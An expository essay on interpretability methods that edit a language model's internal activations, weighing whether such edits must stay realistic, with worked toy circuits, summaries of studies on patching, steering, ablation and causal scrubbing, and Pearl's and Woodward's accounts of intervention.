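# Realism and expressiveness in counterfactual edits to model internals

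## Edits to a model's internal states, and what makes one unrealistic

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and its main experimental method is intervention. Researchers run a network on an input, change some of the numbers it computes partway through, let the run continue, and observe the output. If one component of a language model represents the city that a sentence is about, overwriting that component with its value for another city should change the model's answer to match. A known weakness of this method is that an edit can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behaviour from there may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

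The difficulty occurs in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model answers "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to a circuit of attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Heads called Name Movers act at the last word and copy whichever name they attend to. Another group, the S-Inhibition heads, largely determines which name that is. On 500 ordinary prompts, the Name Movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, then corrupted the prompts in two ways. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" gives another normal sentence, with "John" as its answer, and the Name Movers worked as usual with the names reversed. Adding heavy random noise to the vector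 for the second "John" instead made the Name Movers split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

Zhang and Nanda next put the original values of the S-Inhibition heads back. On a scale where 0 is the spoiled run and 1 the ordinary run, this restored the model's preference for the right name to 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after the noise. A researcher who ran only the swap experiment would conclude that these heads are enough to restore the whole behaviour, while one who ran only the noise experiment would conclude that they restore about half of it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise stopped the Name Movers from working normally, as well as removing information, though they call their evidence tentative.

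### Activations and the common edits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The successive values of these vectors form the residual stream, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe as a direct path from the input layer to the output. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each vector has 3,584 entries. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. An edit, or intervention, replaces or changes an activation during a run and lets the rest of the network continue.

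In the formulas below, t is the activation in the run being edited (the target run), s is the activation at the corresponding place in a run on another input (the source run), and ĥ is the vector that replaces t.

Activation patching copies an activation, or part of one, from the source run into the target run. Its simplest form is whole-state patching:

ĥ = s

This edit requires no training. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, applies it to the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and records the layers at which the answer changes to the source prompt's answer.

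Often the researcher wants to move one piece of information and leave the others alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by swapping a subspace, a chosen set of directions within the activation:

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wt + DWs]

Here W is an invertible matrix that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap. The edit converts both activations to the new coordinates, takes the marked coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and uses W⁻¹ to convert the result back to the original coordinates. If W = I, the edit swaps individual neurons. In DAS, the researcher first writes down a causal model, for example that the network determines whether the subject is singular or plural and then picks the verb. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts W until swapping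 the marked coordinates between "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet" changes the verb as the causal model predicts.

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input:

ĥ = c

The constant c can be a vector of zeros or the component's average activation over a dataset. The average seems safer because zero is an arbitrary value for most components, but the average of many activations may not resemble any one of them.

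A mean-difference edit adds a direction instead of replacing anything:

ĥ = t + α(m₁ − m₀)

The vectors m₁ and m₀ are average activations over two contrasting sets of prompts, for example prompts with and without some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the edit. This is the most common way to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by moving its activations along a chosen direction or path.

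The last of the common edits relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. Its encoder turns t into a long list z of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give an approximation of t, written dec(z). To clamp a feature, one sets its entry in the list to a chosen value α, which gives a new list z′. Jørgensen and Hansen use a version that originated at Anthropic:

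ĥ = dec(z′) + [t − dec(z)]

The bracket is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is added back so that the edit changes only the feature. Since the decoder is linear apart from a constant, the expression reduces to ĥ = t + (α − a)w, where a is the feature's current value and w is its direction. Clamping therefore moves the activation along a fixed direction, as a mean-difference edit does, but by a distance that varies with the input. The clamped values can be large. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites published experiments that multiply feature values by as much as fifteen.

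### Three senses of "natural"

Researchers concerned about unrealistic edits define a natural state in different ways, most often statistically. They run the unedited network on a stated set of inputs and call the distribution of the resulting activations the natural distribution. Many researchers think these activations concentrate in a curved region of much lower dimension than the full space, called the activation manifold, and they judge an edited state by its distance from that region. Grant and colleagues apply this idea to each class separately, so an edit meant to turn a B into an A diverges if the edited state is outside the region that natural A's occupy. These judgments depend on the choice of inputs, because an activation that never occurs on sentences about offices could be common on computer code.

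One can also define a natural state without a dataset, as any state that some possible prompt would produce. This definition allows any prompt but requires an exact match, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered states almost surely fail to meet it. Intuitively, prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so they produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, with gaps everywhere between them. For the proof, they treat the squared distance between a steered state and the state of a candidate prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU, this function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so finding one choice of weights for which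 the two states differ is enough to show that a match has probability zero. The result holds for mean-difference vectors computed from at least two prompts on each side. Even a vector built to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary, position by position. This recovered the original prompt from unedited activations, but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position for the steered activations, they usually got the original prompt again, with no trace of the steered behaviour.

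This result is less damaging to steering than it looks, because if the natural states are isolated points, even a nudge too small to affect anything moves the model's state off them. How close a steered state can come to the state of some prompt matters more for realism, but Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their more practical conclusion is that producing a behaviour by steering does not show that any prompt would produce it in the same way.

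A state can also be unnatural when each of its parts is natural but their combination is not. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study the simplest setting for this, in which component A feeds component B. Suppose that B always computes twice A's output plus one, and that on some prompt A gives 1 and B gives 3. If we overwrite A with 4, a value it takes on another prompt, and let B recompute, B gives 9, which is consistent with the rule. If we instead hold B at 3, the pair (4, 3) breaks the rule, even though each value comes from an unedited run. Overwriting only B with 9 also breaks the rule, because A stays at 1.

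In a trained network, B has many other inputs and the rule is looser, but the problem remains. Whole-state patching inserts an activation taken directly from an unedited run, so the vector at the edited site is one the network produces naturally. But the other token positions still hold values from a different prompt, so the network's overall state may be one that never occurs.

### Realism, expressiveness and kinds of claim

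Realism is how close an edited state lies to the natural distribution. A realism score means little without the dataset and distance measure used to compute it.

The other property that matters is expressiveness, which is how many rival causal hypotheses a family of edits can distinguish. Kadu and colleagues define this precisely using the family's reachable set, which is all the internal states its edits produce. A hypothesis is a function that predicts the output from the internal state. Two hypotheses are distinguishable exactly when they predict different outputs for some state in the reachable set. Any disagreement confined to states outside that set lies in the experiment's blind space.

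The two-component example shows why the properties conflict. Let a and b be the outputs of A and B. One researcher thinks the network's final score is a + b, and another thinks it is 3a + 1, with B playing no part. If they only overwrite A and let B recompute, then b always equals 2a + 1, so the two formulas agree at every state they reach. The formulas give different scores, 7 and 13, at the unnatural state (4, 3), so the network's score there can settle the disagreement. Discarding unrealistic edits can only shrink the set of reachable states, so it never makes two hypotheses easier to separate.

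How much realism an experiment needs also depends on the kind of claim it is meant to support. A natural-mechanism claim is about the computation that produces the output in unedited runs, for example that GPT-2 small uses its S-Inhibition heads to pick out Mary. A control claim is that a given edit is enough to produce a behaviour, for example that adding a particular vector makes the model translate into Spanish. A response claim is about what the network would compute from a specified internal state, whether or not that state occurs naturally.

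Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested a response claim in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of one written state, leaving the visible text unchanged, and checked whether the model would apply the next move to the altered state. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. With edits of the same rank (the number of independent directions they can change) in random directions, it did so on about 2%. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply forced a fixed answer.

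Evidence that editing an activation can control a model's output may not show that the activation is part of the model's natural mechanism. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers language models prefer when any number would do, reports strong steering effects in some settings. In another test, the activation selected for steering was replaced with values recorded under a different instruction. The output hardly moved towards what that instruction normally produces, with progress of 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in three model checkpoints, where zero is no movement. Changing the instruction itself made a large difference, with total variation distances of 0.65 to 0.71 between the resulting output distributions (1 would mean no overlap). The instruction may normally act through earlier positions or several components at once.

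### Why swapping coordinates leaves the natural region

Grant and colleagues prove that one type of edit is certain to produce unnatural states if researchers make enough of them. In their basic two-dimensional case, the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Two of these activations are a source c + u and a target c + v, where u and v are each no longer than r. The edited state combines the first coordinate of the source with the second coordinate of the target. Its displacement from the centre is therefore (u₁, v₂), and its squared distance is u₁² + v₂².

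That sum can exceed r². If the source is at the rightmost point of the disc, u = (r, 0), and the target is at the top, v = (0, r), then the edited state is displaced from the centre by (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther out than the edge. Natural states can have either coordinate, but never both together. The pair (4, 3) had the same problem, but here it occurs inside a single activation.

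This is the worst case for a disc. For two points drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the chance of landing outside is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

The general theorem is that if swapping any coordinates between any two points in a region always gives a point in that region, then the region contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. To prove this, we can choose any value that each coordinate takes in the region, start from a natural point that has one of those values, and patch in the others one at a time from natural points that have them. Each patch is a swap, so every resulting point is in the region, including the last, which has exactly the chosen combination. Among convex regions (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes do not.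 Some non-convex regions also have it, such as the four corners of an upright square.

DAS swaps coordinates after a change of coordinates, so the theorem also applies to it. Swapping a learned subspace is sure to avoid divergence only if every value the subspace takes can occur with every value of the remaining directions. When two quantities are correlated in the data, as they often are, some combinations of their values will be missing. The theorem does not give the size of the resulting divergence in a real model or its effect on the output.

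### How far common edits diverge in practice

For that, Grant and colleagues measured three methods that other researchers had published for language models. These were a mean-difference edit that swaps the model's record of which attribute belongs to which entity, SAE reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns the size of the subspace as well as its direction.

| Method | Model and layer | Edited activations | Natural counterparts |
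|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers | 100 contexts at four token positions, per layer | activations from inputs where the swapped arrangement really occurs |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | the activations before reconstruction |
| Boundless DAS | a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, one layer | 1,000 | activations with the variable values that the edit should install |

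They compared whole sets of activations by Earth Mover's Distance. This metric treats each set as a cloud of equal piles of earth and measures the smallest average distance the earth must be carried to turn one cloud into the other. They computed an approximation to it over all the dimensions of the activations. Two finite samples never coincide exactly, so a distance above zero doesn't by itself show that the edited activations are unrealistic. They therefore used the distance between natural activations and the natural counterparts of the edited ones as a baseline.

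All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than this baseline. Plots of the two directions along which the activations varied most also showed the gap. The plot for the mean-difference edit used layer 10, where the measured distance was smallest, so it does not exaggerate the gap. All three methods had performed well by the usual standard of producing the predicted output.

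Three methods tested in two models of one family are too few to estimate a rate for the field. In the SAE test, Grant and colleagues encoded and decoded activations without changing any feature, so they measured reconstruction error. The clamping formula above adds that error back and then changes a feature, possibly by a lot, so its divergence could be smaller or larger than the one they found.

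In two settings studied by Shih and colleagues, steering vectors worked only at sizes far outside the natural range. One vector converted verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model, and the other translated English into Spanish in a Llama model. The natural change was how much the activation at the steering layer differed between a prompt whose examples demonstrate the task and one whose examples are scrambled. The steering vectors were 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At those sizes they achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the natural activations at that layer and every later one. Scaled down to the natural size, they did almost nothing. Patching in the natural activation at the steering layer alone gave less than 2% of the full effect. The two settings were picked because steering was strong there, so the ratios may not be typical.

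None of these distances shows that an edit is misleading, as Grant and colleagues say of their own measurements. Part of an edit may lie in directions that don't affect the output (the behavioural null-space), and a large displacement there leaves many conclusions intact. A small distance doesn't show that an edit is sound either, which matters more to anyone hoping to use distance as a filter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on ordinary prompts but can influence the output after an edit. Liu and Chen then checked which edits succeeded because of the planted pathways, and whether two common measures of distance from natural activations could identify those edits. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns and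 no higher than 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, the edits that succeeded for the wrong reason tended to lie closer to the natural activations than those that succeeded for the right one. Because the pathways were artificial, the scores can't show how often ordinary models have this problem.

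## The case for keeping edits realistic

An edit is evidence for a claim about the mechanism a network naturally uses only if the network processes the edited state the same way it processes ordinary ones. This is a reasonable assumption when ordinary inputs produce that state. Otherwise, the assumption needs a separate argument. Getting the predicted output isn't enough, because the network may have produced it through a different mechanism.

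Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs on the training inputs, so it shapes the response to a given activation only to the extent that those inputs produce similar activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) applies this point to ablation. Replacing a component's value deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. But the new value can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. It may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the information other components still carry, so that later layers compute activations that never arose in training and that the network has not learned to handle.

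In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method covered later in this section, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes how mean ablation could mislead. In its example, a model predicts a number, and one of its components is irrelevant to the task. Setting that component to its average activation, a value that no real input produces, happens to make the model's answers larger. Mean ablation therefore increases the errors on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the component look important, but reduces them on data where the model guesses too low.

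The danger is greater when researchers train the edit, as in DAS, because training rewards any route to the predicted output. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways and found that training steered the edits towards them.

The argument from training has limits. A state can be unusual for the task under study and still resemble states that occurred elsewhere in the network's training. Networks also handle many inputs that were not in their training data. An unrealistic edit may therefore be informative, but its success alone doesn't show that it is.

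### A circuit that gives the right answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a circuit small enough to check by hand. It takes an activation h with four entries and computes three hidden units:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix W has one row of weights for each unit, and b holds the units' biases. Row by row, the units are:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

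unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations, which average to [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for B. The mean-difference edit from B to A therefore adds [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
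| Natural A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B's into A's, which is complete success by the usual standard. But in case 1 the whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Unit 3 subtracts the fourth entry, which the edit has changed to −0.5, a value that entry never takes naturally. The two units that natural A's use are both off. The edit therefore works through a hidden pathway and doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A.

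Grant and colleagues say that the edit crosses the decision boundary only by activating this pathway, which is true of case 1 but not of case 2. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which has exactly the value it has for a natural A. The success is still suspect because the fourth entry remains at 0.5, a remnant of class B, and contributes 0.25 to unit 1. Without that remnant, the score would be zero. Grant and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including an audit of which ReLU units are on, which would detect the problem in case 1 but not in case 2.

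Another of their examples works without a silent unit. A layer computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the decision depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and y is the average of h₃ and h₄. Take a target [1, 1, 1, 1], for which y is 1, and a source [3, 3, −1, −1], for which y is −1. Copying only h₂ from source to target gives [1, 3, 1, 1], and y becomes −1, the same as the source's value. The patch seems to locate the decision in h₂, even though h₁ cancels h₂ on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, and they also chose the weights of the ReLU circuit by hand. The examples prove that a successful edit can mislead, but they don't show how often that happens.

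### Dormant changes

An edit can also appear to work in every context the researcher tries and then fail in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it they add a context value v and a final layer that scores three classes:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1

The network outputs the letter with the highest score, or the earliest of those letters if there is a tie. For the edited B in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A, as intended, when v is at most 0.75, and C when v is higher.

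No natural activation leads to C at such a low v, because unit 3 is off in all of them. C therefore scores v − 1 and can't have the highest score until v exceeds 1.25, or 1.5 for the second natural A. When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network gives an answer it would never give naturally. A researcher who tested the edit only at v = 0 would see nothing wrong.

In case 2, the edited B has the same hidden units as the first natural A, so the final layer treats the two identically whatever v is. Adding the same vector to two members of the same class leaves a dormant change in one but not the other. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that lies outside the null-space.

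### Moving an edit back to the natural region

A more direct safeguard, proposed by Grant and colleagues, is to correct the edited state before the run continues by projecting it onto the convex hull of the intended class, the set of all weighted averages of that class's natural activations. In the ReLU circuit, the hull of class A is the line segment between the two natural A's, with points [a, 1 − a, 1, 0] for a between 0 and 1. The nearest point on it to either edited B is the midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. All three units are zero there, so the score is 0 and the network answers B. Grant and colleagues conclude that divergence, not a mechanism within the manifold, caused the original flip.

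But the midpoint is also the average of the natural A's, and it isn't an A by the circuit's rule. Along the segment, the score is 0.5(a − 0.5) when a is above 0.5 and 0.5 − a when a is below 0.5, so it is positive everywhere except at the midpoint, where the projection lands. The projected edit may therefore have failed because the projection was badly chosen, and its failure doesn't show whether the direction from B to A captures something the network uses.

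As with mean ablation, an average of natural activations may not itself be natural. If the natural activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is at the centre, where there are no natural activations. The convex hull of a curved manifold usually includes such empty regions. Moving each edit to the nearest activation produced by a real example of A would avoid this, but the network would then answer A whatever edit we had started with, so the experiment would not test the original edit.

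The same weakness affects *reward-lens* (2026), which cites this work. It is a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean relative to the natural spread in each direction. The mean itself has a distance of zero, so the midpoint in the ReLU circuit would get a perfect score. The default threshold of 2 also looks too strict. Under the library's formula, the squared distance of natural activations averages the number of dimensions, so a typical natural activation with 64 entries is about 8 from the mean.

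The library then labels a flagged edit harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference under study, so almost any unusual edit that works gets this label. Its documentation says Grant and colleagues found that a "non-trivial fraction" of large patching effects are spurious. Their paper shows that such effects are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are.

Grant and colleagues also describe a behavioural test. It projects the edited state onto a flat approximation of the nearby natural region, takes the part that the projection removes, and adds it to a range of natural activations. If the output barely changes, the divergence counts as harmless.

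In the ReLU circuit, the removed part is a fourth entry of −0.5 in case 1 and +0.5 in case 2. Adding either one to the first natural A raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5, so the test flags both edits, including the one that the audit of silent units misses. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that dormant changes can still pass if the range of natural activations doesn't trigger them.

### Training edits to resemble natural states

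Corrections made after an edit leave open whether the edit or the correction produced the result. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work, instead favours realistic edits during training. Suppose an edit should make a sentence's subject plural and leave its tense in the present. The CL method collects natural activations from sentences that already have a plural subject and the present tense, and averages them to get a target, h_CL. The loss penalises the edited state ĥ for differing from the target in position or direction:

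L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In the full method, the researcher adds this to the usual DAS loss, with a weight ε that sets how much realism counts:

L = L_DAS + εL_CL

The target is an average, so it can have the same flaw as the convex hull. For class A in the ReLU circuit, the target would again be [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The problem is smaller when the activations that share a set of values cluster tightly around their average.

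Grant and colleagues first added the CL loss to Boundless DAS, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model where they had measured divergence before. The task used continuous values, and the existing dataset contained few natural activations with exactly the values an edit should install, so they generated an input to supply a matching activation for each edit. At small values of ε, the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones, and the edits produced the predicted output as often as before, or possibly slightly more often. Much of the divergence was therefore unnecessary for this model and task, since a more natural edit worked as well as the one found by training on behaviour alone.

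Grant and colleagues then tested a modified loss on artificial data, where they knew which features mattered. Each activation had two informative entries and 16 entries of noise. The informative pair clustered around ten grid points, one for each class, and a small network learned to identify the class. They trained some edits only to produce the predicted class, as in ordinary DAS, and others only on the modified CL loss, which compares edited and natural states within the subspaces that DAS has assigned to the causal variables.

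| Training | Earth Mover's Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

We would expect the distance to drop, because the CL version was trained for closeness and the researchers kept whichever matrix had the smallest distance. The accuracy is more informative, because the edits almost always produced the right class even though this version never used the network's output as a training signal. But it did rely on correct labels for the causal variables, which a researcher with a wrong hypothesis wouldn't have.

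Grant and colleagues tested whether realism has a practical benefit by splitting the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained a network and its edits on one group, then tested the edits on the other. Edits trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence during training was associated with lower accuracy on the new group (slope −0.34, R² = 0.73).

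The correlation is strong, but the effect is small. At this slope, the gap of 0.025 between the two distances in the table corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The 30 runs also combine edits trained on behaviour, on the CL loss and on both, so the data would show the same pattern if the CL loss improved transfer for some reason other than lower divergence. Grant and colleagues describe the loss as a first step, since it reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and they have tried the modified version only in simple artificial settings.

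Other researchers design their edits to be realistic. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a fitted manifold instead of in a straight line, and separate work uses diffusion models to keep edited activations natural.

### Causal scrubbing and the problem of recombination

A simpler way to avoid artificial values is to use only activations the network itself has produced. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, turned this into a general test of hypotheses. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the network. Suppose the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. When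 the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis implies that we can replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3, and C's with one from a run on any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows, with inputs drawn at random. If the hypothesis is correct, the network's average performance should stay the same.

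Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that it could take any value at all. Resampling preserves the usual distribution of the component's values and breaks their connection to the current input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, likewise calls resampling "probably the most principled" form of ablation, because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations.

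The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which setting a component to a constant value hides its role. A model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off, so it learned to use M3 when M2 is missing. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3 instead, so M2 looks irrelevant. Giving M2 a value from another input doesn't trigger this switch, so performance falls and M2's role becomes visible.

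Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels. Two versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed version recovered 72%. They also tested an explanation of how a two-layer language model does induction, which means predicting that whatever followed a word earlier in the text will follow it again. The standard explanation recovered 35%, and a version that allowed information to take several more routes recovered 86%.

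These scores are hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and a team member later commented that they were "pretty confused" about what the numbers mean.

The method guarantees natural values only for the activations it replaces. The most detailed parentheses hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Any component that reads several of them receives a mixture that no real input would produce, so its output may be unnatural too. A low score could therefore mean either that the hypothesis is false or that the mixture disrupted a network the hypothesis describes correctly.

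Redwood Research could reply that the hypothesis allowed every replacement. If breaking a correlation between two activations harms the model, then the model depended on that correlation and the hypothesis left it out. This is a fair defence if the hypothesis is meant as a complete account of the behaviour. It is weaker if the hypothesis is only about which information each part carries, since that could be correct even if later layers need their inputs to fit together in ways nobody has described. The team concedes some of this in the appendix, writing that the combined inputs should remain "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of their usual correlations, though it was unsure which ones matter.

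Recombination can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. If two terms in a sum tend to be high together, drawing them from separate inputs makes the sum vary less. If that variation was hurting the model, the scrubbed version performs better, which raises the hypothesis's score even though the hypothesis leaves out the correlation. Averaging over inputs causes a similar problem. In tests on artificial graphs with known answers, *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* found that false hypotheses could pass when the replacements improved some outputs and worsened others by the same amount.

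A commenter on the original post asked why the method didn't also include edits that should change the behaviour. The reply was that such edits might take the model so far off distribution that a correct hypothesis would fail. However, because the method stays close to natural behaviour, it can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

Li and Janson's results suggest that resampling even one component disrupts the model substantially. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they compared several ablations with the constant value that did the least damage to the model's predictions. All of these methods remove the same information about the input, so any extra damage must come from what the replacement inserts. For the median component, the best constant caused 17.7% as much damage as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Some of the extra damage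 from resampling probably comes from inserting information about a different sentence, which needn't put the network in an unnatural state. Li and Janson optimised the constant only for low loss, without requiring that any input could produce it, yet it was the least disruptive replacement.

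## The case for edits that never occur naturally

The purpose of intervening provides a more basic argument for artificial edits than Li and Janson's result. Researchers intervene because observation can't separate causes that always occur together. An edit that preserves the natural correlations leaves those causes just as hard to separate, so a researcher who accepts only realistic edits may lose the main benefit of editing.

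Suppose a network computes two features, a and b, that are always equal on natural data. Either both are 1 or both are −1. Three researchers propose different formulas for the output:

| Hypothesis | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (−1, −1) | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| output = a | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| output = b | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| output = (a + b)/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Natural data cannot settle the question, because a always equals b there, and the formulas agree whenever the two are equal. In Kadu and colleagues' terms, the differences between the formulas lie in the blind space of every realistic edit. Setting b to −1 while keeping a at 1 makes all three formulas give different results, and any other edit that separates them must also make the features unequal.

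This changes how we might read Grant and colleagues' example of a layer in which h₁ and h₂ always cancel. The patch to h₂, which they present as misleading, correctly revealed that the layer subtracts h₂.

### Surgery on a causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this kind of intervention a mathematical form. A structural causal model contains background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and an equation that computes each of the other variables from its causes. For our network, the equations are:

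a := u

b := u

output := f(a, b)

Here u is the property of the input that both features track, and f is the unknown formula. To intervene on b, we replace its equation with b := −1 and leave u and the other equations alone. Pearl's notation for this is do(b = −1). If u is 1, then a is still 1, and the output is f(1, −1), the value we need. Pearl called such changes "minisurgeries". Each one cuts a variable off from its usual causes and affects other variables only through that variable.

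The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on similar interventions. Roughly, b is a direct cause of the output if some intervention on b would change the output while the other variables stay fixed. The intervention must override b's usual causes and affect the output only through b, but it doesn't ever have to happen. On this view, saying that the network uses a and not b implies a prediction about the state (1, −1), whether or not an input can produce it.

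*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about choosing between rival explanations of a toy network, gives a small example. Observation and simpler interventions left several candidate circuits tied. The author then swapped activations between two runs, so that each candidate worked alongside activations from a different input, and one set of units did better than the others. Versions of that circuit that differed only in their connections remained tied.

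### Changing earlier conditions instead

We can also leave b connected to its causes and ask what earlier conditions would have given it a different value. This is called a backtracking counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) defines it as keeping the equations the same and changing the background variables, preferably as little as possible.

An example of Pearl's illustrates the difference between intervening and backtracking. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on him alone, the captain still gives the signal, the second rifleman shoots, and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, the first rifleman holds fire only because the court never gave the order, so nobody shoots and the prisoner lives.

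*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies backtracking to images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter. To produce a brighter digit, the method also makes the strokes thicker, whereas an intervention on brightness would leave the thickness unchanged.

In our network, b can be −1 only if u is −1, which makes a equal to −1 too. All three formulas then give −1. Backtracking cannot be used to work out what would happen if b were −1 and a were 1, because no value of u produces that combination. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out this limit for any variable that copies another. They also prove that two causal models give identical answers to every backtracking question if they produce the same values from the same background variables. Our three hypotheses all make the output equal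 to u, so backtracking cannot distinguish them.

They don't regard this as a defect, since the two kinds of counterfactual answer different questions. They quote Woodward's view that backtracking counterfactuals are appropriate for asking "how the past would have had to have been different", as in diagnosis, and non-backtracking ones for asking whether one thing causes another. Experiments suggest that people make a similar distinction. People are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects.

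Running a network on a new prompt is pure backtracking, because the weights stay the same and every activation follows from the changed input. Moving an edited state back to the natural region can have a similar effect. If we project (1, −1) onto the line segment between the two natural states, we reach (0, 0), where all three formulas give 0, so the projection removes the disagreement that the edit was meant to test.

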